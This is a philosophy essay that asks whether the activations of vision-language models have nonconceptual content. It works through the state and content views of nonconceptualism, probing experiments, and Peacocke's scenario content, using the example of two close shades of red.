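# State and content nonconceptualism about neural network activations

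## Concepts, content and what a network's activations are

Nonconceptualism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind on which a creature can represent things as being a certain way without having the concepts needed to say what that way is. The debate first centered on human perception, with infants and animals as test cases. It now also bears on artificial neural networks, because they turn pictures and text into internal states that engineers describe as representations.

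The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) illustrates the idea with two colour chips in very similar shades of red, red27 and red29. An observer who isn't an expert on colour can tell them apart, but she has no concept of red27 or of red29 and will judge both chips to be red. Suppose someone photographs each chip separately, gives each photograph to a vision-language model (a language model with an image-processing network in front of it), and asks what colour the chip is. Suppose also that the model answers "red" both times.

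Real models behave much like this. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, had several models name 957 plain colour samples, and one of them, GLM4.1V, answered "blue" for a wide range of blues. A model that gives two shades the same name may still be able to tell them apart. Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, showed models three patches at a time and asked which of two pairs differed more in colour. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 22 of 24 trials and Claude Opus 4.7 in 21, where guessing would give about 12. This test is much coarser than telling apart two neighbouring reds, because the two colour differences being compared always differed by at least four units, on a scale where one unit is roughly the smallest step a person can notice. Even so, the results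 are enough reason to treat naming colours and discriminating them as separate abilities.

### From the photograph to the word "red"

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in numbers and computes new ones. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. Together they form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The layer's activation space is the space of all the vectors it can produce.

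The model's vision encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the design of Google's Gemma 3, which divides a photograph of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Each patch begins as 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 14 by 14 pixels. A learned matrix converts those numbers into the first version of the patch vector. Layers of self-attention then refine the vector by mixing in information from the other patches, as the introductory text *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. The vector for a patch in the middle of the red27 chip therefore depends on the chip's edges and the table behind it as well as on the paint.

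What happens next depends on the purpose. For comparing whole images, engineers want one embedding, a single vector that stands for the entire input. (Words and texts have embeddings too.) The simplest recipe is to average the patch vectors:

*e* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

The average of the vectors doesn't depend on their order, so any record of where a colour was in the picture has to be in the vectors themselves. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the original vision transformer, which instead used a "class token", an extra vector that passes through the layers along with the patches and ends up representing the whole image. Averaging worked about as well once the researchers adjusted the learning rate.

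The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are, and is 1 when they point the same way. Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) used it in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* to compare 50 encoders' embeddings of plain patches of neighbouring shades. It is the natural way to measure how far apart an encoder places red27 and red29.

The language model usually receives the patch vectors, thinned out, in place of the single embedding. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) writes the step as a short formula:

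**V** = φ(Merge*ₛ*(**V**⁰))

Here **V**⁰ is the list of patch vectors. Merge*ₛ* combines each block of *s* by *s* neighbouring vectors into one, which divides the number of vectors by *s*². The projector φ is a learned function that converts the merged vectors to the length the language model uses. Gemma 3 merges by averaging blocks of four by four patches, which leaves 256 vectors for the whole photograph, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. The language model then takes these vectors into its context and processes them in the same way as the vectors for the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step for the Qwen 2.5 VL models.

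The language model then updates all the vectors together, layer by layer. An output layer converts the last vector into a score for every word or word-piece in the vocabulary, and "red" scores highest for both chips. Many different final vectors give the same top word, so we can't tell from the identical answers how much of the difference between the shades reached the last layer.

### Content, vehicle and concept

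The content of a state is what it represents as being so, and this determines when the state is accurate. If a state represents the chip as red27, it is accurate when the chip is red27 and inaccurate when it is red29. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing in a brain or an activation vector in the model.

People who study the inner workings of networks often use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* traces this habit through two well-known papers, where "feature" sometimes means a part of the network, such as a curve detector in an early layer, and sometimes a thing in the picture that the network detects, such as a dog's snout. The confusion matters here because vehicles and contents have different properties. The vector for red27 is not red. It consists of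 finely graded numbers, but we can't yet infer from this how finely graded its content is, or whether that content differs in kind from the content of a thought. Two encoders with vectors of different lengths might both represent the chip as red27.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. Taken literally, this definition would deny concepts to any network that is not conscious. Recombination is what matters in the debate over nonconceptual content, so for that debate a concept is a component of thought that can combine with others. Being able to sort things into categories is not enough to have a concept in this sense. According to the same entry, English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories, and can do so without any representation of /r/ that could figure in deliberate thinking. Similarly, a network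 that reliably answers "red" to red things has not thereby shown that it has the concept of red. Psychologists also use "concept" in a different sense, for the whole body of information a person draws on in classifying something, such as a typical example or a rough theory.

Evans's generality constraint is the usual form of the recombination requirement. It holds that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that the chip is red and that the door is old can also think that the chip is old and that the door is red. Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* distinguishes a weak version of this constraint from a strong one. The weak version is only a claim about which thoughts a thinker can have. The strong version explains this pattern by dividing the ability to think that the chip is red into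 an ability to think of the chip and an ability to think of a thing as red, both of which are also used in other thoughts. A language model can write all four sentences about the chip and the door. The model's output therefore fits the weak pattern, but this is little evidence about whether separable abilities lie behind it.

A further principle linking concepts to content is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conceptual constraint. Under this constraint, anyone stating the content of a sentence or of an attitude such as a belief "should only employ concepts possessed by the utterer or thinker". It would be wrong to describe somebody's belief that her car is in the driveway in the language of particle physics, even if the physics correctly described what makes the belief true, because she does not think of it in those terms. For the same reason, the observer of the two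 chips believes that this one is red, not that it is red27.

The constraint rests on the claims that a statement of content should be faithful to how the subject apprehends the world and that how she apprehends it depends on the concepts she has. Nonconceptualists accept the first claim and reject the second. They think that capturing how she sees the chip may require a description in terms of red27 that would misdescribe her belief.

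### Evans's idea and the ambiguity in it

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans treated a perceptual experience as an informational state of the subject with a certain content, which becomes conceptual only when the subject makes a judgment. *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* takes this passage as the classic source of the discussion. Kelly, in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, finds four ideas behind the claim that perceptual content is nonconceptual. First, people share perception with animals, which on Evans's view lack sophisticated beliefs. Second, perception resists belief, as when two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Third, its content is sometimes bound up with action, so that hearing a sound as coming from the left partly consists in being disposed to turn that way. Fourth, its content is finer than any stock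 of general concepts. Evans doubted that people have "as many colour concepts as there are shades of colour" they can discriminate, and he remarked that the content of a simple photograph can be put into concepts "only with some loss".

Evans's picture resembles the pipeline above. He thought of perceptual information as nonconceptual, and at first unconscious, until it serves as input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. An encoder that feeds a language model has the same structure, but the similarity is only structural and is not evidence that language models think.

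*Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* gives a definition that shows the ambiguity. If a creature can have an experience with correctness conditions while lacking the concepts required to specify how the experience represents the world, the content of the experience can be called nonconceptual. The condition is about the creature's concepts, but the conclusion is about the content. Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, distinguished two views, and the later paper restates the distinction. According to the *state view*, a subject can be in a state with a given content without having the concepts needed to specify that content. According to the *content view*, perceptual states have a different kind of content from thoughts and beliefs. Heck stresses that the state view is neutral about what kind of content perceptions have. On that view,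 a perception and a belief could both have the content that the chip is red27, while only the belief requires the concept.

Conceptualism is the denial of one or both views, which gives four combinations.

| State view | Content view | What follows for the two chips |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | The model can represent each exact shade without concepts of red27 and red29, and the content differs in kind from that of the thought "the chip is red". |
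| True | False | The model can represent each exact shade without those concepts, but the content is of the same kind as a thought's: that the chip is red27. |
| False | True | The model can represent each exact shade only if it has a concept of it, yet the content still differs in kind from a thought's. |
| False | False | The model can represent each exact shade only if it has a concept of it, and the content is of the same kind as a thought's. |

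John McDowell is the best-known defender of the bottom row for human perception. He holds that an observer has a suitable concept of each chip's colour, which she can express by saying "that shade" while she looks. The second row fits Robert Stalnaker, who holds that a state's content is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which the state is accurate. In one sense this makes every content nonconceptual, since believers need no grasp of possible worlds. But it gives perception and belief the same kind of content, so on his account the content view is false. The third row, an odd combination, would fit someone who thought that a perceiver can see the shades only because she has learned concepts of them, although those concepts are no part of what she sees. Some philosophers deny that the mixed rows are stable, because they think each view entails the other.

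Applying any row to a network also requires deciding whose concepts count. Heck's question concerns conscious perceptual states, which a person can offer as reasons for her beliefs. Cognitive scientists also posit states that belong to the visual system and not to the person, such as those that register abrupt changes of brightness early in processing. Nobody expects an ordinary perceiver to have the concepts that vision scientists use to describe these states. An encoder's activations look more like these visual-system states. An encoder by itself also has nothing that could count as a thought, so if it represents anything, the state view is trivially true of it. The claims are more substantive when applied to the whole vision-language model, whose language half at least appears to work with "red".

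### Information carried, used and represented

All of this assumes that the model represents something about the chips' shades. Engineers often call an activation a representation if it correlates with a property of the input. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out a stricter notion, under which an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property.

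Researchers usually test the information condition with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. For the chips, one would photograph red27 and red29 many times in varied light, train a simple classifier on the activations from most of the photographs, and test it on the rest. If the classifier sorts the remaining photographs correctly, the activations carry information about the shade.

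A network's activations can carry a good deal of unexpected information. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) describes probes trained to predict the typical colour of an object, such as yellow for a banana, across 708 kinds of object and ten colours. On colour photographs, the probe for one encoder, DINOv2 Base, was right 77 per cent of the time. On photographs with the colour removed, it was still right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for always guessing the most common label.

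A network does not necessarily use such information. When Chen and colleagues asked the vision-language model PaliGemma for the typical colour of objects in grey photographs, it answered correctly 4 per cent of the time, while a probe on its internal vectors for the same images reached 43 per cent. The low score may partly reflect how the model formats answers or what it tends to say by default, so it does not prove that the information goes unused. But the gap shows that a probe can perform much better than the model itself. A probe's failure is equally hard to interpret. In another model, mPLUG-Owl, a simple probe had difficulty finding the identity of the object in the encoder but found it much more easily one step later, where the visual vectors pass to the language model. The encoder had apparently held the information in a form that the probe could not pick up.

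To test whether a model uses the information about shade in its activations, researchers erase or alter that information, leave the rest unchanged, and observe what the model does. The result could well depend on the question. Erasing the difference between the red27 and red29 chips might not affect the model's answer to "What colour is this?" but might make it answer "Are these two the same shade?" incorrectly. In that case, the model uses the information to compare shades but not to name colours.

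A network's use of an activation is not enough to make it a representation, because a representation must be able to be wrong, and a mere link in a causal chain cannot be. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The common remedy appeals to the state's function. If evolution or learning selected the state for tracking flies, then it represents flies and is wrong when a bee causes it. Once a theory like this supplies a standard of correctness, one can look for errors that would count as misrepresentation. Suppose that red29 in warm light produces an activation that the probe reads as red27, that the model then wrongly matches the chip to red27, and that nudging the activation towards red29 corrects the answer. This would be good,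 though defeasible, evidence that the model had misrepresented the shade.

It is unclear whether training gives any activation the function of tracking such fine differences. Encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images to text, and captions are much more likely to mention a red chip than a red27 one. The difference between red27 and red29 might therefore remain in their vectors only as a by-product that training did not select for. Later training could give that difference a function. In Qwen 2.5 VL, the encoder and language model were later trained together on questions about images, which could have had this effect if enough of the questions depended on telling close shades apart. So two models whose activations separate red27 from red29 equally well may still differ in whether they represent the shades, and a probe alone would not reveal this.

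## The claim about states: representing without the concepts

On the state view, an observer can see the chip as red27 without having the concept of red27, but she needs that concept to believe that the chip is red27. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this contrast between types of state. A type is *concept-dependent* if its states have content and a thinking, perceiving subject can be in one of them only if she has the concepts needed to specify what it represents. A type is *concept-independent* if a subject can be in its states while lacking some or all of those concepts. On the state view, belief is concept-dependent and perception is concept-independent.

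People can plausibly represent things without having the concepts for them. Schmidt (2015), in *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough*, gives the example of a baby girl who crawls towards a blue ball and grabs it. She seems to see the blue ball, but she arguably has no concept of blue or of a ball.

The encoder finishes its work before the language model starts, so one can remove the language model, show the encoder the photograph of red27 again, and get the same patch vectors. Nobody could do a comparable experiment on a baby. If the full model has a concept of red, that concept presumably depends on the language model, which isn't required to produce the vectors.

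This argument has a gap, because the state view concerns states with content, and an activation's content may depend partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Removing the language model might leave the vectors intact but remove their content. A cleaner test would replace the language model with a simple machine that must distinguish shades, such as one that sorts color chips into matching piles. If the vectors represented shades in that machine, they would do so without any concept of those shades, at least on most accounts of concepts.

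### Heck, Crowther, Speaks and Byrne

Some philosophers use different names for Heck's two views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* lists Crowther's terms, "possessional" and "compositional" nonconceptualism. The possessional claim is that being in the state doesn't require possessing the concepts that characterize its content, and the compositional claim is that the content isn't composed of concepts. Speaks (2009), in *Nonconceptual content*, calls a state's content *relatively* nonconceptual if it includes something the subject does not grasp at the time, and *absolutely* nonconceptual if it is of a different kind from the content of beliefs. Byrne (2013), in *Perception and conceptual content*, keeps the words "state" and "content" and thinks the dispute that matters is about content. Schmidt quotes Byrne's possession-based definition, on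 which a state has nonconceptual content if it is possible to be in it without possessing all the concepts that characterize that content.

These versions of the state view are similar, but they can classify the same state differently. Speaks's relative notion describes one subject at one time, while Byrne's definition is about whether a subject could be in the state without the relevant concepts. When a colour scientist who has the concept of red27 looks at the chip, nothing in her perception goes beyond what she grasps, so its content is not relatively nonconceptual. But she may be in a state that she could have been in before she learned the concept, which would make the state nonconceptual on Byrne's definition. Likewise, engineers could freeze an encoder and train the language half of the model to name red27. The model might gain a concept, but this would not show that the encoder had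 ever needed it.

To refute the state view, an opponent therefore has to show that a subject could not be in the state without the concept, not merely that the subject has the concept. A single real case of representing without the concept would be enough to establish the view.

In *Nonconceptualism and content independence*, Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021) leaves open whether the independence should be informational, causal or constitutive, but prefers constitutive. The choice matters for networks because many encoders train on captions written by people who had the concept of red, so those encoders' activations depend causally on somebody's concept of red. It does not follow that having the concept is part of what it is to be in the encoder's state.

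### Why the view fits any theory of content

Suppose that Stalnaker is right and contents are sets of possible worlds. Call the set of worlds in which the chip is red27 *W*₂₇, and the set in which it is red *W*ᵣ. Anything red27 is red, so:

*W*₂₇ ⊂ *W*ᵣ

The observer's perception has the content *W*₂₇ and her belief has the content *W*ᵣ. Both contents are sets of worlds, but the perception is more specific because it rules out more worlds. A colour scientist could believe *W*₂₇, the same content that the observer's perception has. The scientist would need a concept of the shade to have that belief, whereas the observer does not need one to have the perception.

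The same reasoning applies to Russellian contents, which consist of objects and properties. Perception and belief could both have the content ⟨the chip, red27⟩. It also applies if all contents consist of concepts, provided that concepts are abstract things that a subject can fail to master. A perceiver could then be in a state whose content includes a concept she has not mastered.

This neutrality is attractive because it fits our ordinary talk of people believing what they see. Heck notes that on the state view, a belief can simply take over the content of a perception. De Sá Pereira (2015), in *Relativizing the Opposition between Content and State Nonconceptualism*, adds that creatures who cooperate over an object they see from different positions need a content they can share. Russellian or possible-worlds contents can be shared in this way, and he thinks the state view is the right form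 of nonconceptualism for such contents.

Sanhueza Rodríguez takes neutrality further by reformulating the view so that an experience is nonconceptual if the subject need not possess any particular concept to undergo it, whether or not experiences have content. This suits philosophers who think that seeing is a direct relation to objects, but it is no use for activations, because a vector of random numbers also requires no concepts. The claim about networks is worth making only if the activation represents something.

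The neutral view also supports fewer conclusions than people sometimes draw from it. Peacocke argued in 2001 that animals lack concepts, that some of their perceptual contents are the same as ours, and that some human perceptual content is therefore nonconceptual. Speaks finds two meanings of "nonconceptual" in this argument. If the word means "different in kind from the content of belief", the animals' lack of concepts doesn't show that their perceptions have such content. If it means "not grasped by the subject", the conclusion about humans doesn't follow, because humans and animals might share contents that humans alone grasp, and have to grasp. (Bermúdez and Toribio have separate arguments that the state view brings the content view with it.)

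Speaks's objection also limits what we can conclude from removing the language model. An encoder may not need concepts to represent a shade, but the full model might need concepts to be in a state with the same content.

### From possessing concepts to exercising them

Schmidt thinks defining the view by concept possession makes it too weak. You need an address to have a German bank account, but you can't learn from this what a bank account is or what is in yours. Possessing a concept could be the same sort of background condition. Schmidt's other example is Michael Tye's theory of perception, which Schmidt interprets with some caution. On this reading, perceptual contents are nonconceptual, but they must also be available to shape the subject's beliefs, so she must have concepts she could use to form such beliefs. This position seems coherent, but a definition by possession would rule it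 out.

Schmidt therefore asks whether the subject has to *exercise* the relevant concepts to be in the state. Someone might need the concept of red to have colour experiences at all, yet not use it when seeing this chip.

A concept can have an influence without being exercised. In an experiment by Hansen and colleagues (2006), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people adjusted the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey. They made it slightly bluish, and when the banana really was grey it still looked yellowish. Their knowledge of bananas had apparently affected what they saw. Fiona Macpherson argues that someone without the relevant colour concepts could still have had an experience of the same type, so the concept helped cause the experience without being part of it.

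In a vision-language model, whether a state is conceptual could depend on the layer. The image encoder runs without the language model, so it doesn't exercise any concept that depends on the language model. The image vectors then pass through layers that also process words. If the model has a concept of red, those layers may use it when they change the image vectors. On Schmidt's version, the same photograph might then produce a nonconceptual state in the encoder and a conceptual one some layers later.

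### Whose concepts count

To apply either version, we must say who the subject is and what it takes to have a concept. On the most liberal account, a subject has the concept of an F if it can tell Fs from other things, and perhaps act on them suitably. Speaks requires the ability to have thoughts that involve the concept. Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, follows Jerry Fodor in saying that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such, which he explains in terms of having beliefs about dogs. Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, set a stricter requirement: a concept user must be sensitive to what justifies an inference, which they think requires language.

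The encoder alone is the trivial case for the state view, since it has no thoughts, beliefs or reasons, and so it has concepts only on the liberal account.

Now add a classifier that chooses among colour words. A simple one computes a score for each word *c* from the image's embedding *e*, using learned weights *w* and an offset *b*, and outputs the word with the highest score:

*s*(*c*) = *w*(*c*) · *e* + *b*(*c*)

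If engineers trained this system to name colours, it plausibly represents chips as red. It can also be wrong, for instance when it labels an orange chip in dim light "red". Its label "red" never combines with anything else, so on the stricter accounts it represents red without having the concept of red. The case for red27 is no stronger than before, because although the two chips may get slightly different scores, only the highest-scoring word matters, and that word is "red" for both.

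The full model can use "red" in any number of sentences. Suppose it has the concept of red, and that it uses the difference between red27 and red29 when asked whether two chips match. This is the most interesting case for the state view, because the model would have concept-dependent states to contrast with its representation of the shade.

| What having a concept takes | Encoder alone | Encoder with classifier | Full model |
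|---|---|---|---|
| Telling instances from other things | Perhaps even red27, if producing different vectors is enough | Red | Red, and red27 if it can pick out that shade |
| Having thoughts or beliefs that involve it | None | None | Red, if the model has thoughts at all |
| Being sensitive to reasons, through language | None | None | Red at most |

The liberal account leaves almost no cases where the state view applies, since evidence that a system represents a shade would usually also show that it has the concept. Sanhueza Rodríguez warns nonconceptualists against the account for this reason. Byrne's account also threatens the state view. He argues that all perception involves belief and hence concepts, even in lizards and bees. If he is right and the full model perceives, its perception involves concepts too. One can avoid this conclusion by denying that the model perceives, but then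 we learn less about perception from the case.

A model with no word for red27 may still have the concept, since Byrne allows for concepts without a corresponding English expression. The model can also write "that shade", or a numerical colour code. Speaks thinks a person who uses "that color" while attending to a chip normally does have a concept of its colour. Whether the model's words express a thought is as uncertain as it is for "red". Even if they do, the encoder produced its vectors before the model wrote anything, and would have produced the same ones if the model had never learned to write "that shade".

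The harder question is whether the state belongs to the full model or only to its encoder. Evans held that information belongs to a person, and not just to part of her brain, when her thoughts, plans and deliberations systematically depend on it. He contrasted this with blindsight, in which patients who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field can still guess well about what is there. If the encoder separated the two reds but the full model's answers never reflected the difference, the model would resemble such a patient.

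In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what has the content in AI systems that combine a language model with memory and tools. Candidates include the base model, a planning module and the temporary state of the whole system. They suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories. If so, the encoder and the full model could both represent the chip, and one would have to judge the state view separately for each.

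### Subjects with no concepts at all

The verdict on the encoder depends on the assumption that something with no concepts can represent. Peacocke named this assumption the Autonomy Thesis and argued against it in 1992. Many philosophers who accept nonconceptual content have shared his doubt, holding that people can perceive more than they have concepts for, but that a creature with no concepts has no states with content. José Luis Bermúdez replied to Peacocke in 1994. Peacocke at first stood by his view, then changed his mind in 2002.

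Bermúdez's case rests on creatures without language. He and Macpherson argue that having concepts requires being able to give justifications, which requires language, so babies and animals have no concepts. But if we can explain what such a creature does only by mentioning how it represents its surroundings, then it has states with content, and that content must be nonconceptual.

Baillargeon (1987) provides the sort of evidence the argument needs. Infants got used to a screen that rotated through 180 degrees. They looked with renewed interest when the screen seemed to pass through an object behind it, which suggests that they expected the hidden object to stop it. But the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke attributes infants' responses in such tasks to an early *concept* of an object, so the experiment supports autonomy only if one already accepts a more demanding account of concepts than hers.

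If Peacocke's early view is right, an encoder by itself represents nothing, although the same encoder might supply contentful states to a model that had concepts. Bermúdez's argument gives little reason to think the encoder by itself represents anything, because the encoder has no behaviour to explain. A small network without language that uses a camera to guide a robot's hand is a better parallel to the infant. Evans thought that hearing represents where a sound comes from only when it is linked to behaviour in an advantageous way, as when a rat swims towards the sound. The robot could meet a similar condition.

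The arithmetic of the robot's network may already explain its behaviour completely, but in principle an infant's neurons do the same for the infant's behaviour. Heck ascribes content because it allows explanations that group states by what they represent, such as saying that Bob ran across the room because he believed his stuffed dinosaur was there. "The hand missed because the network represented the cup as too far to the left" could be an explanation of this kind. It would cover many different images and activations that we would have to explain one by one using the arithmetic.

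### Edge detectors and zero-crossings

Theories of vision supply another example of states that need no concepts. In David Marr's theory, an early stage looks for *zero-crossings*. Imagine moving across a picture and recording its brightness *I* at each position *x*. At a blurred edge, the brightness changes fastest in the middle, so its slope reaches a peak there and the second derivative changes sign:

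*I*″(*x*) = 0

Ordinary perceivers have no concept of a zero-crossing, and what they believe about the scene does not affect the states that register one.

A network's early edge detectors are similar to those Marr described. In a vision transformer, each number in a patch's initial vector is a weighted sum of the patch's pixel values. If the weights are positive on the left side and negative on the right, the number is large when the left side is brighter. Training can produce such detectors without anyone specifying them. Marr began with an account of what the visual system has to compute, whereas researchers usually find a network's detectors after training and then work out what they do.

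The comparison also shows why Schmidt's amendment matters. Someone who has never studied vision has no concept of a zero-crossing, but a language model trained on vision textbooks can explain what one is. If we grant the model that concept, the model's early edge states are no longer relatively nonconceptual in Speaks's sense. But the encoder doesn't use anything the language model learned from those textbooks, so the states remain nonconceptual on Schmidt's version.

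Raftopoulos and Müller (2006) go further and make insulation from the subject's other knowledge both necessary and sufficient for nonconceptual content. An encoder that receives nothing back from the language model would easily meet this criterion. But the criterion is too strict as a general rule, because the banana experiment suggests that knowledge can affect an experience that someone without the relevant concepts could also have had.

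### Trees, thermostats and a claim that comes too cheaply

Crane's *The nonconceptual content of experience* shows that a definition by concept possession applies very widely. It covers seeing that the sun is shining, the computations of the visual system, and a tree whose 70 rings carry the information that it is 70 years old, since the tree needs no concept of a year. A thermostat also meets the definition. If the state view is true of trees and thermostats, it seems uninformative about minds or networks.

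Part of the reply is that the tree may not represent anything. Crane counts its rings as having content only in a minimal sense, and notes that some philosophers deny them even that. A thermostat is harder to exclude, because its metal strip bends with the temperature, the heating depends on the bend, and people built it to work that way. It can even misrepresent the room's temperature if there is a candle next to it. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, makes the same point with a PID controller, a device that keeps adjusting a machine to bring a measured value closer to a target. Its internal states are also there because they guide successful behaviour.

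The state view can accept that a thermostat represents temperature without concepts, but the claim is uninteresting there because a thermostat has no concept-dependent states to compare with its temperature reading. The observer of the chips has such states, and the full vision-language model may too, so it is worth asking whether they can represent only what they have concepts for.

### Is the content only "as if"?

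John McDowell and John Searle raise the more basic objection that states below the level of the whole person do not literally have content. McDowell holds that they have only "as if" content, so describing an early layer as representing edges would be like saying that a plant "wants" light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this conflicts with the practice of cognitive scientists and with several philosophical analyses of that practice. The appeal to practice is not decisive by itself, since scientists may also find a fiction useful. A stronger reply would need an account of what would make the content real.

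Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) offer such an account in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that a state has content of its own, regardless of how observers interpret it, if it meets the familiar conditions of information, use and selection. Cells in the first visual area of the brain meet these conditions for edges. These cells also misrepresent when they respond to the Kanizsa triangle, a figure in which people see edges that are not there.

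Training can act as selection in a network. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank a language model's answers only by how true they are. Further training on the rankings makes the better answers more likely and preserves internal states because they carry information about the facts. Rewarding correct answers about whether two chips match could likewise give activations the function of distinguishing red27 from red29. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model with image input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in the pixels. An activation selected only for tracking pixel values would not be wrong about the chip when warm light changed those values.

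Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from the idea that relations among activations can mirror relations among things in the world. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of perceived colours and found a modest but statistically significant match. Williams thinks that such a match is not enough for representation, since almost any structure matches something. The models might also be tracking only how people use colour words, which itself partly mirrors the colours. The worry is at least as serious for encoders, because even an untrained encoder with random weights tends to give similar shades similar vectors, since small changes in the pixels usually make small changes in the output.

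Williams therefore adds two conditions. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the activations, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the world. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provide some evidence of this sensitivity. They took a vector that a language model added in going from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and inserted it while the model was processing other countries. This often moved the model towards the right capital, but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

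What counts as success depends on the task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków while most people still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is then wrong if its task is to state the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word. Williams decides which task a model has by looking at how it was trained. For the chips, one could distort the spacing of the encoder's vectors for neighbouring reds and see whether the model got worse at something that training had rewarded. If it didn't, the neat arrangement of those vectors would be no reason to say that the model represents the reds.

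These accounts answer the "as if" objection only for the activations that meet their conditions. They will not satisfy someone who thinks that content requires understanding. Another comment on the later post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more elaborate causal links do not change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, and the state view doesn't need that claim because it requires only states that can be accurate or inaccurate.

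Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if networks have contents, these may not match human concepts at all, because networks learn under very different pressures from humans. "Red27" might then be only our nearest approximation to what an activation represents. The model could be in a state whose content neither it nor the researchers have the concepts to specify.

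## The claim about content: scenes, pictures and maps

The observer's lack of the concept of red27 supports only the state view. Anyone who holds the content view must explain what nonconceptual content is. The most developed explanation is Christopher Peacocke's, from *A Study of Concepts* (1992), which holds that the basic content of a perception is a way of filling the space around the perceiver.

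### Scenario content

To specify what Peacocke calls a scenario, one first fixes an origin and axes on the perceiver's body. Castellano (2018), in *Non-conceptualism, observational concepts, and the given*, describes the usual choice as an origin in the chest, with axes running right and left, up and down, and front and back. Then, for each point that the perceiver can just tell apart from its neighbours, one states whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

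These values leave some things open, such as what is behind the surfaces, so many arrangements of the world agree with them. The scenario content covers all of these arrangements. Peacocke's chapter *Scenarios, concepts and perception* (1992), in Tim Crane's collection *The Contents of Experience*, describes it as a "spatial type". The perception is correct if the actual scene around the perceiver falls under the type, and incorrect otherwise. A *positioned* scenario also ties the origin and axes to a real place, real directions and a time, so there is a definite scene to compare it with.

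The person looking at the chips does not need any of the concepts in this description. Her scenario has a surface of shade red27 at a definite distance in front of her, but she does not represent that distance in centimetres.

Her belief that the chip is red seems quite different, because it picks out a chip and attributes a property to it, whereas the scenario assigns values to points without singling out the chip. But a follower of Stalnaker could reply that a scenario is only a set of possible worlds with a perceiver marked in each, and so is the same general kind of thing as the content of a belief. The definition alone therefore does not establish the content view, which also requires a reason to use scenarios for perception and something else for belief.

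### Building a scenario from patch vectors

Gemma 3's encoder is a convenient example because its 4,096 patches form a regular grid. Let the camera be the origin, with axes running right, up and forward from the lens. The position of a patch in the grid then gives a direction. Suppose the camera's focal length equals 896 pixels, and the centre of the patch is 231 pixels to the right of the middle of the picture and almost level with it. The direction is

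θ = arctan(231 / 896) ≈ 14°

to the right of straight ahead. Suppose also that probes on the patch vectors give three estimates for this direction. The nearest surface is 0.80 metres away, give or take 0.05 metres. It faces the camera to within ten degrees. Its colour is within one just-noticeable step of red27. Repeating this for every patch gives a set:

*S* = {*w* : |*D*ᵢ(*w*) − *d*ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every patch *i*, and likewise for slant and colour}

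Here *w* is a way of filling the space in front of the camera, *D*ᵢ(*w*) is the distance in *w* to the nearest surface in the direction of patch *i*, *d*ᵢ is the estimated distance, and δᵢ is the tolerance. The scenario is correct if *S* includes the actual layout when the photograph was taken. The scenario allows a chip at 0.83 metres but not one at 0.90 metres.

This standard is severe, because one patch outside its tolerances makes the whole scenario incorrect. If each patch independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being within its tolerances, the scenario would be correct less than 2 per cent of the time. For an encoder, it would be more useful to ask how accurate the scenario is, or which regions are accurate.

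It is also unclear what should set the tolerances. For a person, they depend on the differences she can discriminate. For a model, a probe's error is a poor substitute, since it partly measures how good the probe is. A better method would be to change the scene slightly and see when the model's behavior changes.

### Scale and the missing body

A single photograph often leaves absolute size open. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, a chip of width *H* at distance *d* in the middle of the picture has a width in pixels of

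*h* = *fH* / *d*

In the picture, a chip five centimetres wide at a distance of 0.8 metres is 56 pixels wide, and so is a chip ten centimetres wide at 1.6 metres. Unless something of familiar size is nearby, a viewer can't tell from the picture which chip it shows.

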